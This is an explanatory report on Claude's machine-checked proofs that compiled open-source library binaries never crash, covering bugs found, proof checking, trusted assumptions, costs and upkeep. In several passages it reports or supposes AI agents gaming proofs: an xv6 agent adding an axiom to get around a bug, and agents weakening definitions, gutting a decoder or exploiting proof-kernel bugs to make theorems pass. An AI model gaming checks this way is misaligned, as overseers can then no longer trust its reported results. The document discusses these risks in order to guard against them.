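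Working on the binary made it easier to bound stack use. The C++ standard sets no limit on the stack and doesn't specify how much of it a call uses, so a proof about the source would have needed an extra assumption. In the binary, a function usually reserves its stack space with one instruction near its start, which subtracts a fixed number from the stack pointer. Claude could take the exact size of each call from the code and multiply it by the maximum call depth.

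## Bugs found and fixed during the proofs

OpenNET reports that, while building the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Many proof attempts stall only because they lack a fact about the program. But if the code can write outside a buffer, the theorem is false and further work on the proof is wasted.

### Telling a gap in the proof from a bug

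When a proof gets stuck, Rocq shows the agent the known facts and the remaining goal. The agent can look for numbers that satisfy every fact but violate the goal, then check whether the program can reach that state. The copying loop could not, and the reason was the clause missing from the invariant.

If the program can reach the bad state, the agent can work backwards to find an input that causes it and run the harness on that input. A crash or an ASan report then confirms the bug without relying on the agent's reasoning.

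Working backwards matters because a function can be unsafe without making the harness's theorem false. For example, `copy_name` overflows if `n` is −1. If every caller in the binary passes a length from 0 to 8, the agent can add that condition to the function's precondition and continue the proof. An application that passes −1 would still trigger the overflow.

Agents don't always look for a counterexample. Agents at Category Labs spent days trying to prove false statements, and one of the xv6 agents worked around a bug by adding an axiom. An obvious remedy is to have a stuck agent search for a failing input as well as a proof, but the press accounts of the library project don't describe its instructions in that much detail.

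Once Claude had confirmed a bug, it could patch the source, recompile it and resume the proof. For `copy_name`, the patch would change the check to `if (n < 0 || n > 8) return;`. The new binary needs its own theorem, but most contracts and invariants for the other functions still apply. The finished theorem holds for the patched version but is still false for the version people had already installed.

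### Patches and maintainers

Proving the patched version is a useful check on the patch. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a co-author of a study in which half of the AI-written security patches didn't work. A patch might fix an overflow for one kind of input and leave it for another. Ordinary tests can miss this, but the proof would fail again.

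A no-crash theorem can't show that the patched program still works correctly. An agent could remove any crash from a decoder by making it return immediately, and the theorem would then be very easy to prove. Someone still has to run the library's own tests and read the change.

OpenNET reports that Claude prepared fixes, but not how many the maintainers received or accepted. Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard gives some idea of how quickly maintainers usually release fixes, although it covers all vulnerabilities that Claude models have found in open-source software, most of which are probably unrelated to the proofs. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and released fixes for 629, about one in eight of the vulnerabilities reported.

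Checking the reports is slow too. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Claude's 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 94% of those reviewed. Anthropic says this human review limits how fast it can disclose bugs. As a result, many of the project's patches may well have existed only in its own copies of the libraries when it announced the proofs.

### An overflow in libexpat

OpenNET mentions buffer overflows and logic errors among the bugs but does not break them down by kind or severity. Even two hundred bugs would average more than one per library, but that average may be misleading because Claude also attempted targets that it did not finish.

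OpenNET identifies only one bug by number, CVE-2026-56132 in libexpat, a C library for reading XML. Anthropic's dashboard lists it as a medium-severity write past the end of a heap buffer, which is memory the program allocated while running. To trigger the bug, an XML file must have a deeply nested document type definition, the part that declares what the rest of the file may contain. It must also use an external entity, a named piece of text stored outside the main document. A fuzzer that makes small random changes will seldom produce both, because most changes to a deeply nested declaration make it invalid.

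Anthropic reveals a bug's details only after its disclosure window closes, so libexpat's maintainers should have had the report before the entry appeared.

libexpat had other problems. CESNET's *libexpat fixes 5 vulnerabilities*, a notice from the Czech research network, lists five more flaws in versions up to 2.11.0, the latest release at the time. It rates two of them high severity. In one, disclosed on 27 November, an XML document with repeated attribute declarations takes so long to process that it can put a service out of action. Even a completed proof for libexpat would not necessarily have excluded this flaw, because the theorem sets no time limit.

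### A counter that fails after 20 MB

According to press accounts of the project's technical report, a decompressor had a counter that underflowed only on a rare input of about 20 MB. An unsigned counter underflows when a program subtracts from it while it is zero, which makes it wrap around to a very large number.

Such a bug can depend on the size of the input. Suppose, as an invented example, that a decompressor has a table with 10 million free entries and stores that number in a 32-bit unsigned counter. For each two-byte code of a certain kind, it fills one entry and subtracts 1 from the counter without checking for zero. After 10 million of these codes, or 20 MB, the counter is at 0. The next code changes it to 4,294,967,295, and the program keeps writing as if the table had room for that many more entries.

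Fuzzers usually limit inputs to much less than 20 MB because larger inputs take longer to test. A harness that processes 100 MB a second can try 100,000 inputs of 1 kB in a second, but only five of 20 MB. The default limit in AFL++ is 1 MB. libFuzzer, which cJSON's harness was originally designed for, uses a limit of 4,096 bytes if it starts without example inputs.

Raising the limit would not help much in this example. AFL++ records roughly how often each part of the code ran, but by default it puts all counts of 128 or more in one group. It therefore treats an input with 200 of the codes the same as one with nine million, so the higher count doesn't lead it to keep the longer input and build on it. It also generally prioritizes short inputs because they run faster.

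The number of passes hardly matters for the proof. The invariant is that the counter equals 10,000,000 − `k`, where `k` is the number of these codes read so far. Before each subtraction, the proof has to show that `k < 10,000,000`. The agent can't show this because a 64 MB input has room for 32 million codes, but it can tell from the failed goal how large an input to try.

If the theorem's limit had been 16 MB, `k` could not have exceeded 8 million, so Claude could have proved the theorem with the bug still in the code.

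Proofs also have to cover events that are rare on a test machine, such as `malloc` running out of memory. Some of the hundreds of bugs may be failures to handle these events. An attacker would often find these bugs less useful than an overflow in libexpat.

### Finding bugs without a complete proof

A bug that fuzzing missed might still have been found without a proof. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google uses on the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. Over six months, BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45 vulnerabilities, and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped, though the overlap was about 60% in separate experiments. In both cases, each tool found many bugs that the other missed.

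Claude might therefore have found many of the library bugs just by reading the code. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), the Frontier Red Team tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks implicit rules about how it should behave. The simplest methods worked best. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the top two as code review by agents and informal correctness proofs. In an informal proof, the model tries to argue that a program is correct and treats each failure as a sign of a bug, much as in the repair loop but without a proof kernel.

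If the only aim is to find bugs, writing 180 million lines of Rocq is probably inefficient. The formal proof is more useful once the agent stops finding bugs, because an informal argument that seems correct may still contain a mistake.

Writing a precise model can also expose bugs before anyone has verified the whole program. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about it. By November, 4,071 functions had passed review by a second agent, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory from ordinary Python code. The accepted work covered only 16% of CPython. Tolmach and Klaus write that formalising code is a very effective way to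 find bugs but does not by itself establish that the code is correct.

### Seven planted bugs in a Python interpreter

In the library project, Claude used Verus to verify a new Python interpreter written in Rust. The project also used this interpreter to compare proof with random testing.

Verus works on source code. The programmer writes conditions next to each Rust function, and Verus uses an SMT solver to check that the code satisfies them for every permitted input. This invented function should add 1 to a line number, but it contains a bug:

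```rust
fn next_line(n: u32) -> (r: u32)
    requires n < 1_000_000
    ensures r == n + 1
{
    if n == 777_216 { n } else { n + 1 }
}
```

`requires` gives the precondition and `ensures` gives what must be true of the result `r`. A random test has a one-in-a-million chance of using the bad number, but Verus reports an error immediately because the `ensures` condition doesn't hold on the first branch.

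According to press accounts of the technical report, the researchers inserted seven bugs into the interpreter as a test. The proof caught all seven, including five that random testing missed.

Seven bugs are too few to give a precise success rate. A method that catches 65% of such bugs would catch all seven about one time in 20. The evidence comparing the two methods is somewhat stronger. They disagreed on five bugs, and the proof did better on all five. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in 32.

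A larger problem is that the result depends on which bugs the researchers chose. A sound verifier can't accept code that violates its specification, so the test mostly measures whether the specification was detailed enough to exclude those seven bugs. If `next_line` had only the condition `ensures r <= 1_000_000`, Verus would accept it with the bug in place. Seven successes suggest that the interpreter's specification is fairly thorough, but they are weak evidence about the much looser requirement that a library harness doesn't crash.

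A proof can also fail after a harmless change, because the solver may need a new hint or invariant. A fuller test would include harmless edits and count how often the researchers could tell them from bugs, but the accounts describe no such control.

The 99.95% agreement with CPython is evidence about whether the specification describes Python correctly. If the known edge cases were the only differences among the 1.7 million random programs, then with about 95% confidence, other differences occur in fewer than one in 570,000 programs from the same generator. That is a good result for typical programs, but random testing had missed five of the seven planted bugs. A mistake in the specification could be just as hard to find this way, and the proof would not reveal it because the interpreter would reproduce it.

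The interpreter's proof also covers only the Rust source, so it depends on the Rust compiler being correct. Faisal describes a bug in that compiler that went unnoticed for more than seven years until Claude found it. The bug let a five-line program, written in the part of Rust that is meant to be safe, read memory it had already released.

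## How the proofs were checked and what must still be trusted

According to press accounts of the technical report, Rocq's proof kernel replayed each proof, Rocq listed its unproved assumptions, and people reviewed the theorem and the machine model. The project did not rely on Claude's judgement that a library proof was finished.

### Replaying a proof

According to the same accounts, replaying the proof for one harness takes between 30 minutes and several hours of processor time. If the average is three hours, all 239 would take about 720 hours, which a 64-core machine with enough memory could finish in half a day.

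A proof file can do more than state proofs. It can load extensions into Rocq and turn off some of the kernel's checks. For example, Rocq normally rejects this definition, because `loop` calls itself with the same argument and would never finish:

```text
Fixpoint loop (n : nat) : False := loop n.
```

`False` is a statement with no proof. If a file turns off Rocq's check for endless recursion, Rocq accepts the endlessly recursive function `loop`, and `loop 0` counts as a proof of `False`, from which every other theorem follows. A careful reviewer therefore also runs Rocq's standalone checker. It reads the compiled proof in a fresh process, without running tactics or extensions, and can report any checks the file turned off.

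### Hidden assumptions and altered statements

The command `Print Assumptions` lists everything a theorem relies on that nobody has proved. For a library proof, the output might look like this (the example is invented and simplified):

```text
Print Assumptions harness_is_safe.

Axioms:
  functional_extensionality : functions that always give equal results are equal
  malloc_blocks_separate    : malloc never returns a block that overlaps another
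```

Functional extensionality is a standard axiom that many Rocq proofs use. `malloc_blocks_separate` is a claim about the program that an agent should have proved. Proofs that end in `Admitted` appear in the same list, so an agent can't hide one among 750,000 lines.

`Print Assumptions` lists the axioms a proof depends on, but it doesn't show whether the theorem states the right property. It could expose an axiom that an xv6 agent added to get around a bug. Another assumption, that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, was harder to notice because it was part of the theorem. An agent could also make a theorem easier to prove without changing its wording, by changing a definition it uses so that, for example, failed assertions no longer count as failures.

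The usual protection is to keep an approved copy of the statement where the agent can't edit it, and to have a program compare that copy with the statement the agent proved. The comparison must cover every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check against an approved specification, which Google DeepMind's proofs about the messaging app Signal had to pass. In the library project, a program generated each statement from a harness, so an outsider with the same program could regenerate the statement and compare the two.

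### Bugs in proof kernels

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's kernel, in alternative checkers for Lean and in other proof assistants, after AI models became good at finding them. These bugs make Kleppmann's 2025 view that it was virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a proof checker look too confident. Some people began to worry that an agent might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a difficult proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

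Lean's developers recommend running several of the 36 checkers now available, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a formally verified checker. Lean users turned to it in November, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared.

Rocq's standalone checker shares much of its code with the kernel, so some bugs would affect both. Rocq's developers keep a public list of serious past bugs, many of which involve unusual features of the logic or the fast evaluators that the kernel uses for large calculations. A proof that `k < C` before a store is unlikely to need unusual features, and it would be surprising if hundreds of proofs depended on a kernel bug by accident. Mistakes are more likely in the statement or the machine model.

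### The published proofs

According to press accounts, Anthropic initially published proofs for 60 harnesses from 25 libraries, a quarter of the harnesses and a fifth of the libraries. These targets needed no code changes, which lets outsiders compare them with the libraries' ordinary releases but also makes them an unrepresentative sample.

To recheck one of the proofs thoroughly, an outsider would need to:

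1. Build the harness from the library's source with the same compiler and options, and confirm that the result matches the published binary byte for byte.
2. Generate the theorem from the binary and compare it with the published one.
3. Replay the proof in Rocq and in the standalone checker.
4. List the theorem's assumptions.
5. Read the definitions that the theorem uses.

Replaying all 60 proofs in Rocq would take 30 processor hours if each took half an hour, or 300 if each took five hours. No outside group seems to have reported a full recheck by early December 2026.

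Mathematics has a similar backlog. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. The post recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and says nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

### The trusted base, item by item

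A proof about C source and a proof about a binary require people to trust different things:

| Item | Proof about C source | Proof about a binary | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of C | Trusted | Not needed | Addresses treated as ordinary numbers |
| Compiler and linker | Trusted | Not needed | A missing length check |
| C library | Usually trusted | Covered by the proof | A `strcmp` that reads too far |
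| Proof kernel | Trusted | Trusted | A gap accepted as a proof |
| Theorem statement | Trusted | Trusted | A crash counted as a normal exit |
| Instruction model | Not needed | Trusted | A store that changes the wrong byte |
| Linux model | Usually left unstated | Trusted | A `read` that always returns every byte |
| Loader | Usually left unstated | Trusted | A read-only block marked as writable |
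| Physical processor | Trusted | Trusted | An instruction that ignores memory permissions |

A proof about source code usually doesn't mention system calls, but the C library makes them, so anyone who relies on the proof still trusts Linux. A proof about the binary replaces this unstated assumption with a written definition of how system calls behave. People can inspect and test the definition, but it can still be wrong.

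Leip and Keles differ on how much this reduces what must be trusted. Leip expects a complete model of a binary to be smaller than a complete model of a source language. Keles agrees that machine instructions are probably simpler to model, but considers the remaining trusted base huge because the processor and Linux process models both need further validation.

The model's loader builds the starting state from the binary file. Linux normally places the stack at a different address each time a program starts. It also passes environment variables and other data, which musl's startup code reads. A theorem about one stack address and an empty environment would not cover other runs. The model therefore has to allow every starting state that Linux can produce, or users have to start the program exactly as the model assumes.

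The processor can also behave differently from the model. In 2024 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found that some RISC-V chips had faulty instructions that wrote directly to physical memory, ignoring the operating system's permissions. On such a chip, another program could overwrite the data of a program that Claude had proved safe.

### Where the compiler still matters

The theorem removes the need to trust the compiler only for someone who runs the exact binary it covers. A build for an x86 laptop can behave differently. If a RISC-V processor divides an integer by zero, it produces a number with every bit set to 1 and continues. An x86 processor signals a fault, and Linux normally kills the program. A library that divides by a length from its input could therefore satisfy the theorem on RISC-V, as long as it handled the result safely, and still crash on an x86 laptop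 when that length is zero.

A compiler could also weaken the theorem by removing code from the binary. If the compiler wrongly concluded that a harness's call to the parser had no effect and deleted the call, Claude could easily prove that the remaining code never crashes. The theorem would be true but give no evidence about the parser.

The compiler matters even more if the binaries include ASan's checks, because those checks help define what counts as a memory error. If the compiler left out the check before one store, the theorem would no longer rule out every overflow at that store. The code that sets the shadow bytes is just as important, because every ASan check would pass if that code left them all at 0.

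### Testing the model against real behaviour

A mistake in a model is dangerous if it leaves out something the real machine can do, because the theorem may then not cover every real run. Some other mistakes are harmless. For example, if the model lets Linux refuse a request for memory that the real system would grant, Claude has to prove more than necessary, but the theorem still covers the real runs.

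Tolmach and Klaus recommend looking for errors in any model that can be run as a program by differential fuzzing, which means running the model and the original on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. For a library harness, someone could run OSS-Fuzz's saved inputs in the model and on a RISC-V computer with Linux, and check that both runs end the same way. Comparing the registers after every instruction would find more errors but take longer.

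OpenNET doesn't mention any such tests for the library project. The closest evidence comes from xv6, where small tests exposed a mistake in the researchers' disk model and the proof exposed one in the official Sail model. A new model of Linux system calls probably contains mistakes too, unless someone has tested it at least as thoroughly.

Tests cover only the cases someone tries, but a processor model is much easier to test than a library. A 64-bit RISC-V processor with the usual extensions has around two hundred kinds of instruction, and most do one simple thing to one or two registers. A tester can try each with zero, the largest and smallest numbers, and many random values. A model of Linux is harder to test because the result of a system call can depend on what the program did earlier.

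### True theorems that prove too little

Tolmach and Klaus warn that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. This matters most when a language model wrote both and nobody has reviewed them. Their example comes from a benchmark called SysMoBench and involves Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines and uses a published algorithm called Raft to keep them in agreement. The benchmark's researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd's Raft code. Claude returned essentially the description of Raft from the appendix of the original paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, the specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

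The library proofs avoid this problem for the program itself, because each theorem is about the binary's actual bytes rather than a rewrite of the program in another language. The instruction and Linux models could still be wrong, but all 239 theorems use the same models, so reviewing them thoroughly is worth the time.

Tolmach and Klaus also show how a specification can make a false claim provable. Researchers gave an AI tool the incorrect step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The tool translated the step into a Lean theorem but declared `x` to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem never applies, and Lean accepts a proof of it.

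A harness theorem could be empty in a similar way. If the Linux model's `read` always returned zero bytes, cJSON's harness would receive an empty input and return immediately. The theorem would be true for every input even though the parser never ran. A reviewer can rule this out by running the model on valid JSON and checking that execution reaches the parser.

The bugs Claude found are also evidence that code can fail in the model, because proof attempts stalled on real overflows. This evidence is strongest for the libraries with those bugs, but most of the published proofs may come from libraries where Claude found none.

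### Errors in half of a benchmark's specifications

Specifications are often wrong even when experts write them by hand. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examines CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification. An AI system must write its own specification from the description and prove that the two specifications are equivalent. It must then write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference specification.

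Sosso and colleagues tried this with three AI agents, including Claude Code. In its first run, Claude Code proved its specification equivalent to the reference for only 59 problems. It attributed 66 of the other cases to errors in the reference, nine to errors in its own specification, and another 22 to English descriptions that allowed two reasonable readings.

After further runs and checks, the researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. These tended to be too weak, for example by allowing any result for inputs outside the expected range. The researchers sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted them all. Earlier automated testing had flagged only 18 problems.

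Ambiguity in the problem descriptions was hard to remove. For 105 of the problems, the researchers asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of the description. Claude wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 were equivalent to the reference.

When a theorem is generated from a harness, nobody has to turn an English description into logic, which is the step that caused most of this trouble. The requirement that a program doesn't crash is also much less ambiguous than a description of what it should compute. CLEVER's rate of about 50% is therefore a poor estimate of how many of the 239 statements are wrong.

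But errors in generated statements would be less independent than errors in handwritten specifications, because a mistake in the program that turns harnesses into theorems could affect all 239 statements. The advantage, as with Theorem's lf-lean, is that reviewers can concentrate on one program.

A generated statement can also cover less than it seems to. Suppose the model's memory limit were 256 MB. cJSON's records for a list of zeros take 32 times as much memory as the text, so cJSON would run out of memory on lists longer than about 8 MB. The harness would then return normally. The theorem would hold for every input under 64 MB, but it would give no evidence about how cJSON handles a 20 MB list on a machine with more memory.

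### What people mean by "formally verified"

Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties a proof covers. When verification took years, readers could usually assume researchers had chosen worthwhile properties, because their reputations depended on it. Other researchers also reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far too much for that kind of scrutiny.

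A recent example of the confusion is SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced a collaboration to verify all of its core "chips", which here are software components. The work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system (Gunton, 2026, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*), but someone who read only the announcement could easily have expected more.

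In Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a developer of verified cryptographic libraries reports that large verified components remained free of bugs over ten years, while bugs repeatedly appeared in the unverified code connecting them to other software. The lean-zip bugs fit this pattern. A binary proof covers the connecting code inside the harness, but not the code that an application uses to call the library.

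Keles credits Anthropic with stating the result's limitations and trusted base in its announcement. Anthropic describes the result as proving "security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries", which is close to the wording Keles recommends. Readers could still think the proofs cover all the code in each library. A more exact claim for cJSON would be that one RISC-V binary, built from its fuzz harness, finishes without a crash or detected memory error on any input under 64 MB, in a model of Linux with one thread and limited memory.

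### Proofs that nobody reads

In the 1970s Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal verification could not give programs the certainty of mathematics. They said mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and that proofs about programs are too long and boring for any of this to happen. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits the debate now that AI has made verification popular.

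The 180 million lines of Rocq are an extreme case of what the three authors had in mind. The proof kernel answers part of their objection, because it checks every step however long the proof is. But it can't notice that a theorem is uninteresting or explain why it is true, as human readers can. Gavran points out that people already understand programs less well when AI agents write them. A proof that a parser never crashes does little to improve that understanding if nobody can follow the proof.

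People can still read the part of the text that determines what the theorem means. For xv6, that part was about 0.3% of the text. For Signal, Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model for 6.5 million lines of proof, or 0.4%. If the library project's trusted definitions were the same length, a reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half weeks of full-time work. Most of that reading would apply to all 239 theorems.

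## Cost, reuse and upkeep of the proofs

People have to review the machine model only once, but every harness needs its own proof. Most of the cost of writing a proof is for tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A common English word is often one token, and a line of Rocq is perhaps a dozen.

Developers who send requests to a model through its API, the interface for other programs, pay by the token. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives prices for Opus 5.5, which came out a month before the announcement of the proofs, and compares them with those of Opus 5:

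| Price per million tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading new text | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Writing text | $25.00 | $20.00 |
| Storing text for later steps | $6.25 | $5.00 |
| Rereading stored text | $0.50 | $0.20 |

The last row matters most for agents, because the model rereads the earlier conversation at every step. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and at each one it rereads 100,000 stored tokens, writes 500 and stores 1,000 new ones. With Opus 5.5, the rereading costs $20, the writing $10 and the storage $5, for a total of $35. The same work with Opus 5 would cost about $69.

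### A rough price for one harness

Claude produced about a billion lines of text for the library proofs, which allows a rough estimate of their cost. If tools printed half of those lines and Claude wrote the rest at 12 tokens a line, it wrote six billion tokens. At Opus 5.5's price, that is $120,000, or about $500 for each of the 239 harnesses. Writing was only two-sevenths of the cost in the example above, and the same proportion here would bring the total to $420,000, or about $1,800 per harness.

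The xv6 project's costs lead to a similar estimate. Its 1.6 million lines cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, and at that rate an average library proof of 750,000 lines would cost about $1,400. The estimates agree partly by luck, since a subscription is a flat fee and can be much cheaper than the API for heavy use. The real cost per harness could easily be several times higher or lower. Even $10,000 would be a tiny fraction of the cost of the 20 person-years spent verifying seL4.

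### Opus 5.5 against Opus 5

According to press accounts of the technical report, the project also compared Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on 36 small verification tasks. Opus 5.5 finished half of them with about 40% fewer tokens.

The saving in money should be larger, because the price per token also fell. If the saving applied equally to every kind of token, the $69 job above would cost about $21 with Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also gives a figure of 40%, but that is the reduction in the total cost of typical workloads, from lower prices and lower token use combined.

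The result covers only 18 of the 36 tasks and gives no information about the harder half. Small tasks also leave out much of what makes a whole harness expensive, such as changing the contract for `malloc` and then repairing every proof that used it.

### Does speed double every two months?

Theorem measured the verification speed of seven models released from May to September 2026. According to press accounts, speed doubled about every two months, a roughly fourfold improvement over the period.

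Seven points support a trend more strongly the more closely they follow it. If the releases were evenly spaced over the four months and a typical model were within 20% of the trend line, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time would be about 1.4 to 3.2 months. If a typical model were off by 50%, the interval would run from about one month to more than a year. So the data could be good evidence that models improved quickly over the summer but poor evidence of the exact rate. They are weaker evidence about 2027, because a forecast to the end of that year extends the trend for more than three times as long as the measurements lasted.

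Speed is also different from cost. A provider can make a model faster by running it on more hardware, which may raise the cost. Cost can also fall without any gain in speed. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on most work, and Franzen puts its API price 60% lower.

### Using a proof again

The harness binaries share a lot of code, including startup code, the memory allocator and other parts of the C library. In cJSON's proof, about 570,000 of the 630,000 lines concern code outside cJSON. If all 239 proofs contained that many lines about the same code, those lines would make up 136 million of the 180 million total. That estimate overstates the duplication, because programs use different parts of musl and those in C++ need another library. But the overlap suggests that a second proof could take much less work than the first.

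Proofs about some functions are easy to reuse. For example, musl's `strcmp` has 14 instructions that use only registers and the two strings, and its branches encode how far to jump instead of an absolute address. The linker can put these bytes anywhere without changing them, so one theorem can cover every location.

A proof about the allocator is harder to reuse. The allocator calls other functions and uses variables stored elsewhere in the binary, and the instructions that do this contain distances that vary between programs. The length of a function can also vary, because a RISC-V compiler often reserves two instructions for a call and the linker replaces them with one if the called function is within about 1 MB. A reusable proof therefore has to treat the addresses as variables, or a tool has to insert the new addresses and run the proof again.

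Press accounts name three libraries for which Claude adapted existing proofs: libcups (printing), freerdp (controlling a computer remotely) and libzmq (passing messages between programs). They also report that agents sharing a workspace used 17% fewer tokens. These agents can use contracts that other agents have already proved.

A saving of 17% is small compared with the share of the text that seems to be duplicated. One likely reason is that tools printed much of the duplicated text, so avoiding it saves many lines but few tokens. Agents also spend tokens finding and understanding each other's work, and a contract written for one program may be too weak for the next. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) still lists reusing proofs across shared dependencies and lowering token costs among the ways the method needs to improve.

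### The estimate for Nix

Nix is a package manager, a program that installs software along with everything the software needs. Its collection has more than 100,000 packages and records exactly which packages depend on which others, so it is convenient for estimating the benefit of sharing proofs.

According to press accounts, Theorem estimates that verifying OpenSSL, a cryptography library, would cost about $220,000. Nearly 16,000 Nix packages depend on OpenSSL, so that is about $14 per package. A separate OpenSSL proof for each package would bring the total to about $3.5 billion.

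Theorem also estimates that covering 95% of the machine code in the collection by the end of 2027 would cost about $134 million. That is only 609 times the figure for OpenSSL, although the collection includes web browsers and compilers far larger than OpenSSL. Theorem therefore probably used 2026 prices for OpenSSL and the lower prices it expects by the end of 2027 for the whole collection.

The table shows how much the total could depend on that expectation. Its figures are based on the assumptions that cost halves whenever speed doubles, that the $134 million figure relies on a halving every two months, and that all the work is done at the final price. The 14 months between the announcement and the end of 2027 allow for seven halvings, which would reduce the cost of the work by a factor of 128.

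| Time for cost to halve | Total at the end of 2027 | When the total would reach $134 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $134 million | December 2027 |
| 3 months | $675 million | July 2028 |
| 4 months | $1.5 billion | February 2029 |
| 6 months | $3.4 billion | April 2030 |
| No further fall | $17 billion | Never |

If progress slows only from two months to three, the total is five times as high. Someone with a fixed budget could instead wait about seven months longer. Waiting is cheaper under all of these assumptions except the last, but the software stays unverified in the meantime.

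### What the money would buy

The estimate also depends on technical work that the project had not done when it published its results. Thousands of Nix packages could share one OpenSSL proof because they normally load OpenSSL as a separate file when they start, but the project's machine model covers only statically linked programs with one thread. The work would also have to cover x86 and Arm processors, which most Nix users run.

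Lim and colleagues report that the project built its C and C++ code with ASan and a similar tool that detects undefined behaviour, a detail missing from the press accounts. The proofs are therefore about test builds. Nix packages don't normally include those checks, so proofs about them would have to cover different binaries and define memory errors differently.

A larger uncertainty is how much of a library has been checked when it is called verified. Lim and colleagues examined 29 libraries with published proofs and found that the libraries' fuzz harnesses call an average of 22.1% of the functions the libraries offer to other programs. For cJSON, the figure is 6.5%. These percentages count only functions the harness calls by name, not the internal code those functions reach.

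A proof may also miss a bug if its harness calls a function only once. The paper gives the example of an invented library that opens a block of data, reads pieces of it and closes it. The library compares each requested length with the size of the whole block, not with what is left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so a proof can succeed despite this bug.

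The researchers therefore wrote replacement harnesses that turn their input into a sequence of calls, in any order that the library's documentation allows. They call 89.3% of the functions on average. They are harder to prove because they need an invariant about the library's state after any number of calls. In the example, the invariant is that the current position never passes the end of the block, and trying to prove it would expose the bug. The researchers have released the harnesses as challenges for others to prove, so nobody yet knows what such proofs cost.

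They left out OpenSSL because it offers more than 2,000 functions, and they thought a harness for all of them would be too large to review properly. Spread across those functions, Theorem's $220,000 would come to at most $110 each. That may pay for the tokens, but not for many hours of an expert's time to decide how each function should behave. According to Tolmach and Klaus, such decisions have already become the bottleneck as proofs get cheaper.

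### When the binary changes

Each theorem applies to one exact sequence of bytes, so any change to the binary leaves the new version without a proof. How much of the old proof needs repair depends on what changed.

The patch to `copy_name` that rejects negative lengths may be among the easiest. It replaces `n > 8` with `n < 0 || n > 8`. A compiler can combine the two tests into one by using an unsigned comparison instead of a signed one, because a negative number becomes very large when treated as unsigned. The patched binary may then differ from the original by a single instruction, and the rest of the proof can stay almost the same.

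Most patches also move code. Suppose a patch adds one four-byte instruction, which moves a later function from address 70,000 to 70,004. An earlier instruction at 60,000 that calls this function must now jump 10,004 bytes instead of 10,000, so its bytes change even though nobody edited its source code. A tool can usually update proofs for changes like this because the invariants are still true.

A new compiler version can be much more disruptive. It may keep a loop's counter in a different register, which requires only a change of names in the invariant. But it may replace a loop that copies one byte at a time with one that copies eight at a time, followed by a second loop for any bytes left over. The proof then needs an invariant for each loop and must show that at least eight bytes remain before each eight-byte copy. Such changes can affect thousands of functions at once.

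There is little evidence on how well agents handle all this. Lim and colleagues report that Claude received extra credit in the library project for proving which inputs a patch affected. Such a proof could help with upkeep. If a patch changes the program's behaviour only for negative lengths, the old theorem still covers the other inputs.

For xv6, the median proof update took 35 minutes of agent time. Those updates followed changes to xv6 itself, so they are weak evidence of how long repairs would take after a compiler change. Lim and colleagues hope that agents will routinely repair proofs as libraries evolve, but they have not tested this. No one seems to have published figures for repairing the library proofs after a compiler upgrade.

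If each proof repair cost 5% as much as the original proof and each package changed four times a year, upkeep for the Nix collection would cost about $27 million a year at the prices behind the $134 million estimate. Nix also rebuilds the packages that depend on OpenSSL whenever OpenSSL changes. The rebuilt files contain OpenSSL's new location on disk, so their bytes differ even if their instructions are the same. A practical system would need theorems that allow for such differences.

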